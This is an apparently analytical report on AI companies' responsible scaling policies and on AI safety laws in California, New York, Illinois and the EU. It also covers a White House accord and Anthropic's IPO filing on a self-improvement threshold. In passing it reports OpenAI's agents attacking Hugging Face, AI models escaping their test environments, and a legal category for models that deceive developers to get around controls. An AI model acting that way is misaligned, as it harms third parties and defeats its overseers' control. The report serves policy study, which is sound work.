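Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have committed to a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve any release above a certain level of capability. Neither promise depends on what competitors do or requires a technical breakthrough. The collective action argument may justify dropping the pause commitment, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic left out less demanding promises like these. They add that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should lobby harder for strong regulation than it has.

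### An example with two developers

Whether a promise to hold back does any good depends on what the other developer wants. The numbers in the following example are invented. Each of two developers, A and B, chooses either to hold back until its safeguards are ready or to proceed. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
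| **A proceeds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gains a point by proceeding whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 1 instead of 0 if B proceeds. B is in the same position, so both proceed and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is called a prisoner's dilemma.

If A promises to hold back whatever B does, B proceeds and gets 4 while A gets 0. A can instead promise to hold back only as long as B does. If each can check what the other is doing and respond in time, B must choose between both holding back, which gives it 3, and both proceeding, which gives it 1, so B holds back. A has the same reason to keep its promise, because B would respond if A cheated.

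Checks can deter B from cheating even if they sometimes fail. Suppose A has a probability *p* of catching B in time to proceed as well. If B cheats, its expected payoff is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 4 = 4 − 3*p*. This is less than the 3 it gets from holding back whenever *p* is greater than one-third.

Now suppose B is slightly behind and thinks the danger is small. B gets 1 if both hold back, because it stays in second place, and 2 if both proceed. It gets 5 if it proceeds alone and still gets 0 if it holds back alone. A's payoffs stay the same.

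| | B holds back | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **A proceeds** | 4, 0 | 1, 2 |

B can now get at most 1 by holding back and at least 2 by proceeding, so it will proceed whatever A promises. If A holds back anyway, B gets its best possible outcome and A gets its worst.

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that the present race does not fit the prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. He chose not to name them, so readers can't check the claim against their conduct. If it is true of even one serious competitor, that company could take the lead while all the others held back. Karnofsky also said that the situation could change.

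OpenAI's recent statements suggest that it may be closer to the willing partner in the first table. InfoCom reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's leaders had called for shared safety standards, so that more cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage. OpenAI also complained that it has to make costly safety decisions, such as its recent pause, without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A verifiable agreement could solve that problem. But calling for shared standards is easy, and a company that preferred to race could do it too.

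Even if a promise can't persuade a reluctant rival to hold back, it may make it easier to design a law that stops the rival from proceeding. With the payoffs in the second table, the penalty for proceeding would have to exceed 1 point to stop B if A had promised to match B's choice, 2 if A were going to proceed regardless, and 4 if A were going to hold back regardless. The last penalty is the highest because B would gain most by proceeding alone. On these numbers, conditional promises work best alongside regulation, and an unconditional pause makes the regulator's job harder.

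Anthropic's promise to delay until it matches careful competitors is conditional in this way, but it will be hard to apply until developers can inspect one another's safeguards.

### Did other developers retreat too?

GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting its new forms of openness. If that happened, their policies should have weakened after February 2026, and the evidence would be stronger if they cited Anthropic or its arguments. If all the companies were responding to the same commercial pressure, policies should have started to weaken earlier and at several companies.

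Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, Google DeepMind made some safeguards depend on other developers in February 2025, and OpenAI added a similar clause that April. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for reducing risks, while Fortune emphasised that the company could now release models it would previously have held back. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company can demand better safeguards for dangerous models while allowing itself to release more of them.

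Three competing companies made similar changes within about six months, which could reflect common pressure or imitation. Google DeepMind and OpenAI could have taken the idea from Anthropic's October 2024 text, or all three could have taken it from METR's proposal, public since 2023. OpenAI's revision can't have started Anthropic's larger retreat, though, because Karnofsky began pushing for what became version 3.0 in February 2025, two months before OpenAI's change.

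After February 2026, OpenAI did not follow Anthropic in the way critics had feared. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In August it announced tighter controls. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had paused some training for two weeks, isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. The monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covered, an expense that a company looking for an excuse to relax would probably not have taken on.

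OpenAI then moved towards the kind of gate that thezvi finds missing from Anthropic's policy. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. The company also said it was holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

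These changes don't show that Anthropic's retreat was harmless. OpenAI attributed the August measures to its agents' attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Without those events, it might have loosened its policy or left it alone. A company can also adopt stricter practices without making its policy stricter. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and the new version could require more monitoring but give the company more freedom to continue when a safeguard is missing. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy similarly combined more disclosure with a weaker promise.

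Anthropic's reasoning may have influenced OpenAI more than its decision to weaken its policy did. Both companies now want developers to argue that a model is safe, in what is called a safety case, and rely less than before on fixed lists of safeguards. Both also say that strict standards should apply to every developer. But OpenAI says safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so it didn't need to get the idea from Anthropic. It also had commercial reasons to want common rules after its own costly pauses.

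The record isn't enough to separate Anthropic's influence on other developers from pressures they all faced. OpenAI's response is only one case, and OpenAI would probably have changed its policy after the July attack whatever Anthropic had done in February. A better test would compare all the other developers' policies before and after Anthropic's revision. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026, so such changes can be followed closely. The most useful policies to compare are those of the seven other companies that still had conditions for halting development in December 2025. If several of them dropped those conditions soon after February, without an incident or a new law to explain it, the case that Anthropic's revision influenced them would be much stronger.

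## How have these policies shaped law?

On 1 January 2026, California became the first American state to make the largest AI developers publish a safety policy and follow it. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union (EU) has imposed a comparable duty since August 2025. All these laws adopt the central idea of a responsible scaling policy, but the three American ones leave nearly all decisions about thresholds and safeguards to the developer.

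| | What the developer must publish | Who checks | Maximum penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation | Since 1 January 2026 |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | The same | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | From 1 January 2027 |
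| **Illinois, SB 315** | The same, plus a summary of a yearly audit | Independent auditor; emergency management agency; Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then up to $3 million | Some duties from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| **EU, AI Act and code of practice** | Summaries, where publication helps to reduce risk | AI Office of the European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

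### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the enacted text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, protects unreleased model weights and uses outside assessors. It must also cover risks from models the company uses internally.

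With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries about internal use, normally every three months, and report any critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. A company that fails to follow its own framework can be liable for up to $1 million, the same limit as for failing to publish one.

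The law resembles the company policies, but it sets a much lower bar for a catastrophe than Anthropic did in 2023. A single incident qualifies if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. A company may disregard information that people could find elsewhere in a similar form, unless the other source is also an AI model. Anthropic's first policy had a similar rule.

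The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Most categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would not obviously qualify. Two months later, Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts whether the state should extend the definition to more kinds of loss of control, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

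### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to match California's law more closely, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, so a developer risks $1 million for its first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. The final act also drops the June 2025 version's ban on developers releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

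New York kept some terms that are stricter than California's. The amended text published by the New York State Senate requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter in its framework, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Under New York's act, developers must report an incident within 72 hours. They also pay for the new office that administers the act, and that office can write rules requiring further disclosures. An early draft of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General change the law's definitions by rule, but legislators removed that power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

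Illinois went further with SB 315, the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit within 30 days of receiving it and give the state the full report on request, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

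The auditor mainly checks compliance with the act's framework requirements. This should expose a company that ignores its own policy, but is less likely to help if the company follows a weak one.

### The European code

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep their models secure. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how they can do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it meets the act's requirements.

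Under the code's safety and security chapter, each signatory writes a framework much like a responsible scaling policy, with risk tiers, planned safeguards and criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The signatory gives the AI Office this framework and a report on each model. The public may see less than in California, because signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps people assess or reduce the risks.

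The code is stricter than the American laws about when a company must stop. Signatories commit to continue developing or releasing a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. This is close to the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February 2026, although the company still writes the criteria. The AI Act also lets the Commission demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model.

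The possible fines also differ greatly. A fine of 3% of yearly revenue would be $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. In California, the same company would risk $1 million per violation.

### What became law and what did not

Karnofsky expected legislators to build on what companies already did. A safeguard is easier to require, both politically and practically, if many leading developers have adopted it or agree that it matters. The legislatures of California and New York gave nearly the same reason. Both said in their laws that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", and that a law was necessary because not all developers disclosed enough.

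METR's comparison of twelve company policies is a rough check on this explanation. SB 53 requires a framework to address five of the nine elements that METR looked for: safeguards, accountability, updates, security for model weights, and capability thresholds. Nine to twelve companies had each of these. The law does not require the other four, which are a schedule for tests, full elicitation of a model's capabilities, conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development. Seven to nine companies had each of those. The match is good, but it does not prove the explanation, because METR made its comparison after SB 53 had passed and some companies may have revised their policies with the law in mind.

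The most important omission from the law is a duty to pause. California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. If the developer finds them inadequate, SB 53 prevents the release only if the developer's own framework does. Even then, the developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

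The American laws also contain rules that did not come from the usual company policy. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, requires companies to tell the state about incidents, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A group of academics whom Newsom had asked for advice recommended the first two.

### "Trust but verify"

In September 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill that critics faulted for creating new liability for harm from AI and requiring developers to be able to shut down their models (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). He then asked three scholars to help the state find another approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) summed up the resulting principles as "trust but verify".

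Bommasani and colleagues reasoned that the science of testing AI models is immature and much of the expertise is inside the companies, so a legislature that prescribes detailed methods may prescribe the wrong ones. They also thought outsiders know too little to judge the companies' claims. They therefore wanted the state to draw on the companies' expertise, make them disclose more, and set up independent checks, such as outside evaluations, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. The resulting evidence would help legislators write better rules later.

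SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on verifying their compliance. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group is right about the text, which requires companies to send information but does not provide for audits or inspections.

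A year after the law passed, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting it into practice. The guide defends the approach as a critical first step, but calls on California to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Officials can't tell whether a company's summary is right unless they can test the model or have access to someone who can. One of the guide's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 report, has joined Anthropic.

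Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also treat the level of detail in the frameworks as one of the choices that will shape the law's effect. Suppose, for example, that one company promises to block at least 95% of weapons requests in a standard test before it releases a model, while another promises "appropriate" safeguards. Both release models that block 90%. The Attorney General would have a clear case against the first company and hardly any case against the second, although the public is equally exposed to both models.

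A legal duty to follow their own policies gives developers a reason to write vague ones, unless someone can require detail. New York is better placed to require detail because its act requires a detailed description and its new office can write rules.

### Did voluntary policies become a floor or a ceiling?

Company practice could become the minimum that regulation requires, as Karnofsky hoped. It could also limit regulation, if legislators require no more than companies already accept, or put off stricter rules because the companies seem to be regulating themselves.

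The legislative history is good evidence of a ceiling on what these laws require. *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that SB 1047 originally provided for third-party audits and that SB 53 does not. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* (Andrews) reports that New York's bill was cut back after pressure from the technology industry. New York is the stronger evidence because its legislature had already passed the stricter version. Once California had turned company practice into law, Hochul could use that law as the standard for weakening New York's bill.

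It is harder to show that the voluntary policies held the laws back. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, when at least three leading developers already had policies, so the policies did not persuade legislators that a law was unnecessary. Broadband Breakfast attributes Governor Newsom's veto to the technology industry's objections, while the Future of Privacy Forum cites his call for regulation based on an empirical analysis of where AI is heading. Neither reports that he argued the companies' promises were enough. Letters from lobbyists or testimony from his advisers might show that the policies had more influence than these accounts suggest.

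The companies also disagreed with each other. Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. OpenAI had concerns about SB 53, Broadband Breakfast reports. No company sponsored SB 53. A California Legislature analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sources: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

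Anthropic's support for a transparency law can be read as concern that companies might stop disclosing, or as support for a rule it already met. In June 2025, when Republicans in Congress proposed to block state AI laws for ten years, Amodei opposed the proposal in a newspaper article and called for a federal transparency standard instead. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he noted that Anthropic already published such information and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies. He argued that a law might become necessary to keep companies disclosing, because their incentives could change as models became more powerful. This is a sound argument for a legal minimum, but such a law would also have required little change from Anthropic.

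Illinois then went above the supposed ceiling by keeping audits in its law. State representative Daniel Didech said that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already carry them out, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. This fits Karnofsky's explanation, except that the existing practice was mostly that of auditors. Companies still influenced the details. Legislators addressed concerns from Anthropic and others with amendments that clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information, and they moved the starting date from 2027 to 2028.

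California has also begun to add to its law. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that set standards for AI auditors but don't require developers to hire one (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). On 18 November he released recommendations that go much further. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards, and developers would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Officials could order an emergency shutdown or cap the use of AI to build its successors (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

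These are still recommendations, but if California enacts them, companies there will no longer write their own minimum standards. The laws of 2025 required little more than companies already did, but about a year later the governor who had vetoed SB 1047 was asking for more. The voluntary policies are only part of the reason, because the November proposals came after dozens of incidents in which AI models had escaped their test environments.

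### How the laws changed the policies

SB 53 had been in force for eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. The law could not have prevented this, since it lets a company revise its framework. It may not have applied to the commitment at all, because Anthropic had written a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53 and kept the RSP alongside it.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that Anthropic will, if necessary, make one submission for the law and another "for real". OpenAI likewise keeps its document on legal duties separate from its Preparedness Framework. In both cases the company can keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the law obliges it to follow.

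A reasonable argument for keeping a company's voluntary policy separate from its legal document is that this leaves room to experiment. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared if-then commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company releases early and improves as it finds faults. He wanted policymakers to accommodate this constant revision. If companies could be fined for breaking any experimental promise, they would probably make fewer of them, and lawyers would make the rest as safe as possible for the company.

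The drawback is that the experimental promises stay voluntary. SB 53 offers some protection because it bans developers from making misleading claims about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever those claims appear. But a promise that a company made in good faith and later abandoned is hard to call a false statement. To know what a developer is legally bound to do, readers therefore have to check the compliance document and compare it with the policy the company advertises.

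The compliance document may become the more widely used of the two. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the closely aligned laws of California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in those states and nationwide. A company could probably use much the same text to meet the framework requirements of all three.

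### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Congress has passed no comparable law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that discouraged states from regulating AI. Since then, the main federal dispute has been whether a national law should override state laws.

OpenAI wants a national framework. Its blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, says that the world needs more than voluntary commitments and individual company policies, and calls for harmonised legal frameworks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank that published a marked-up copy of the blueprint, objected that Congress could override state laws quickly, but the testing methods and qualified assessors that a federal system needs would take years to develop. Until then, nothing effective would replace the state laws.

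A Republican and a Democrat in Congress have released a draft of a "Great American AI Act". Under the draft, large developers would hire independent organisations to audit them, and the federal government would license and oversee these auditors, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). This resembles the Illinois audit but adds federal oversight.

The White House has preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a company faces less legal risk if it breaks the accord than if it breaks the framework it published under SB 53.

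In June 2026, four months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic said that transparency was no longer enough. The Decoder reported that the company wanted mandatory outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and a government agency able to block unacceptable models.

On 30 November, Amodei turned this into five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to undergo outside testing and audits, admit embedded evaluators, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.

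The fifth principle is the closest to the original responsible scaling policies. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a model that reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and the authorities could stop its training or deployment if it did not. This is an if-then commitment with a regulator in charge of the pause, and it also addresses Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone.

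Amodei wants a federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states could exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. thezvi agrees with both points but doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't game. Others consider the proposal too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

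The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for a federal law, but perhaps not for one this strong. Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, writes that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks that better security for model weights could win that much support, and that whistleblower protections, incident reporting and emergency shutdown switches possibly could as well. California already has laws on whistleblowers and incident reporting.

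## Have they changed the public debate about AI risk?

The first responsible scaling policies divided the people who were most worried about AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. When Anthropic and METR published their proposals that September, some people who wanted AI development to slow down saw them as a practical way to get a pause, while others saw them as a way to make continued scaling look safe.

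### The dispute over pausing

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued for the policies in an October 2023 post, *RSPs are pauses done right*. He welcomed the campaign for a pause because it built public support for regulation, but he thought it lacked a coherent policy. A responsible scaling policy supplies the details that a simple demand for a pause leaves out, using tests to determine when a company has to stop and required safeguards to determine when it can start again. Hubinger considered good policies a necessary first step. When a critic wanted supporters to admit that a moratorium, a global limit on computing power or a licensing regime would also be welcome, he agreed.

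The same critic accused supporters of defending one kind of policy while promoting another. The kind they defended would name the tests, the dangerous abilities and the score at which a company had to act. The policies companies were likely to publish would be vaguer, but would share the ideal version's reputation. The critic mainly feared that policymakers would come away with too favourable an impression.

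Another commenter under *RSPs are pauses done right* objected to the demand for concrete proposals. The commenter argued that if nobody knows how to measure the danger, a company under pressure to name a test will name one anyway and produce "the appearance of understanding rather than understanding itself". Researchers would then study the dangers they already had tests for and stop looking for others.

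The two camps also meant different things by a pause. In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky described the pause he would choose if it were up to him. The whole world would stop making AI more capable, building the hardware most useful for large training runs, and working on algorithms that could contribute significantly. Development would resume only as far as it could go with negligible risk of catastrophe, and then stop again. He thought it plausible that this would take decades. Under a responsible scaling policy, by contrast, a single company stops until its own safeguards are ready, and a company that builds them early enough never has to stop.

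The critics had the stronger argument. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 without having announced any pauses under it, and the company now concedes that its tests can't determine whether a model is dangerous. Hubinger's point about concreteness has held up better. When Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in November 2026, he still wanted to tie any halt to capability thresholds, as the 2023 policies had, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

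### The zone of ambiguity

The policies' designers expected thresholds to settle some of these arguments. Once a model crossed one, the developer could show evidence to governments and rivals, and more people would agree about the risk. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that this "did not play out in practice", although it had seen some of the effect. The company blamed a "zone of ambiguity", in which tests can no longer show that the risk is low but don't show that it is high.

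For example, suppose there is a 20% chance (the numbers here are invented) that a new model could coach a novice through making a biological weapon. The company gives the model some quick biology tests. A dangerous model would pass them 95% of the time, but a harmless model that has memorised a lot of biology would pass 70% of the time.

If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 20% to 4%, and the company can reasonably release it. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 25%. The company can't call the model safe then, but a government that asks for proof before restricting an industry will notice that the model is still probably harmless.

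Only a much harder test would convince that government. To raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 90%, a dangerous model would have to be 36 times as likely to pass as a harmless one, so fewer than 3% of harmless models could pass. A laboratory trial with real volunteers might come close to this standard, but the one that Anthropic supported was inconclusive.

The ambiguity arises partly because the same threshold is meant both to trigger safeguards and to convince outsiders of the risk. A careful company should act on weak evidence, because waiting for proof could be disastrous, but it needs strong evidence to persuade a sceptical outsider. If it sets its thresholds cautiously, as the policies recommend, it will add safeguards when it still can't show anyone else that they are needed.

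### The biology warnings of 2025

Anthropic's announcement in May 2025 had this weakness. The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards with the release of Claude Opus 4, saying it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. It did not claim that the model had definitely done so.

OpenAI made a similar announcement in July, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as "High" in biology, its level for systems that could meaningfully help novices, and added stronger safeguards. It described this as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

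Developers came closest to the agreement Anthropic had hoped for. Bengio and colleagues found that several of them strengthened their safeguards that year for similar reasons. But each developer had its own tests and models, so they may have reached the same conclusion separately. OpenAI's policy would have required it to act on its own results even if Anthropic had never published anything.

The announcements had little visible effect on the federal government. In June 2025, a month after Anthropic's announcement, Republicans in Congress were trying to block state AI laws for ten years. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and California enacted SB 53 that September, but legislators had introduced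 both bills before either company's announcement.

### The cyber rating of September 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, its highest level, a month after reporting early evidence that the model might reach it. OpenAI's 2025 framework reserved that level for a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The rating was a stronger claim than the companies had made in the biology cases, where they acted because they couldn't exclude a danger.

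The response over the next few weeks looked much like what the policies' designers had wanted. Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer of access for outside evaluators, six companies signed the White House accord, and Governor Newsom asked experts whether California should widen its reporting rules.

The rating probably deserves only a small part of the credit. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a well-known company that could confirm what had happened, in July. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) presents Amodei's essay as a response to Coxon. A real attack and a public resignation are easier to understand than a rating on a company's own scale,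 and neither required a responsible scaling policy.

### A threshold in a stock-market filing

Anthropic disclosed the most consequential of the four threshold decisions in its IPO paperwork. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Many people fear that such AI could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems faster than people can follow.

A company planning an IPO in the United States files a prospectus, which it can amend. In the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared three versions of Anthropic's prospectus and the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2.

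| Date (2026) | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed in the past to notice an acceleration until afterwards |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
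| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold |

The last two entries are compatible because the system card is about one model, while the amendment is about Anthropic's research as a whole. The company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet this threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and the company says Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to that. The other is to "observe or expect" twice the baseline rate of AI progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have. Making researchers twice as productive would not be enough, because progress also depends on other inputs, such as computing power. Automation must also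 plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

The evidence before November put Anthropic very close to the threshold, a twofold acceleration in AI progress. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was below that level. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. At that rate, a year of work would fall short of two years' ordinary progress by about eleven days, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

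On 5 November METR published a broader assessment, based on internal data and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. The policy also uses a factor of two, but it compares the present rate with a baseline drawn from 2018 to 2024. Readers of the news could easily have taken METR's finding as proof that Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

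Letting the company act on expectations is sensible. By the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for the results would always be late. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a measurement. As Zinner points out, the amendment doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the company's forecasts. Anthropic says it removed information that could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the redactions left the public with little of the evidence for a serious claim.

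### Who responded to the filing

Anthropic had once planned to take its evidence to governments and other companies at such a moment. Two days after the second amendment, Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so readers had to notice that a paragraph in a very long filing had changed.

The general and financial press in several countries covered the rather technical threshold for AI self-improvement. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relayed a TechCrunch report on the first amendment, and Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* relayed Gizmodo's account of the change between the two. Playtech.ro correctly explained that the decision did not mean AI could already improve itself without people. On the eve of the IPO, the Financial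 Times ran the story under a headline about "new safety fears". However, many of these journalists were reading the filing only because of the record-breaking share sale.

Campaigners responded by attacking Anthropic. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute published a statement condemning the company for racing towards recursive self-improvement. The signatories included the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman, as well as Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The signatories also demanded limits on Anthropic's political influence. The next day more than 100 people gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Coxon told reporters there that "the companies are the problem", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's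 $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. Police arrested about four members of another group, Stop AI, who had blocked the entrance.

Under the original plan, people would trust a warning from a company that had crossed a threshold, and the warning would increase the pressure on everyone else. In November the pressure fell mainly on Anthropic, the company that had given the warning. This was partly fair, since Anthropic was describing a danger that its own research was helping to create.

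Experts may have moved closer together about how soon the danger could arrive. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, said that people disagreed greatly until recently about how long recursive self-improvement would take, but that experts now broadly agree it won't take long. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the acceleration that METR reported very unexpected. Both statements come from HeadTopics' *Anthropic impulsa IA autoevolutiva ante alertas de riesgos catastróficos*, a repost that doesn't name its original source, so they may be unreliable. If they are accurate, METR's measurement did more to change minds than Anthropic's declaration. METR is independent, and it explained its finding at greater length than Anthropic explained its decision.

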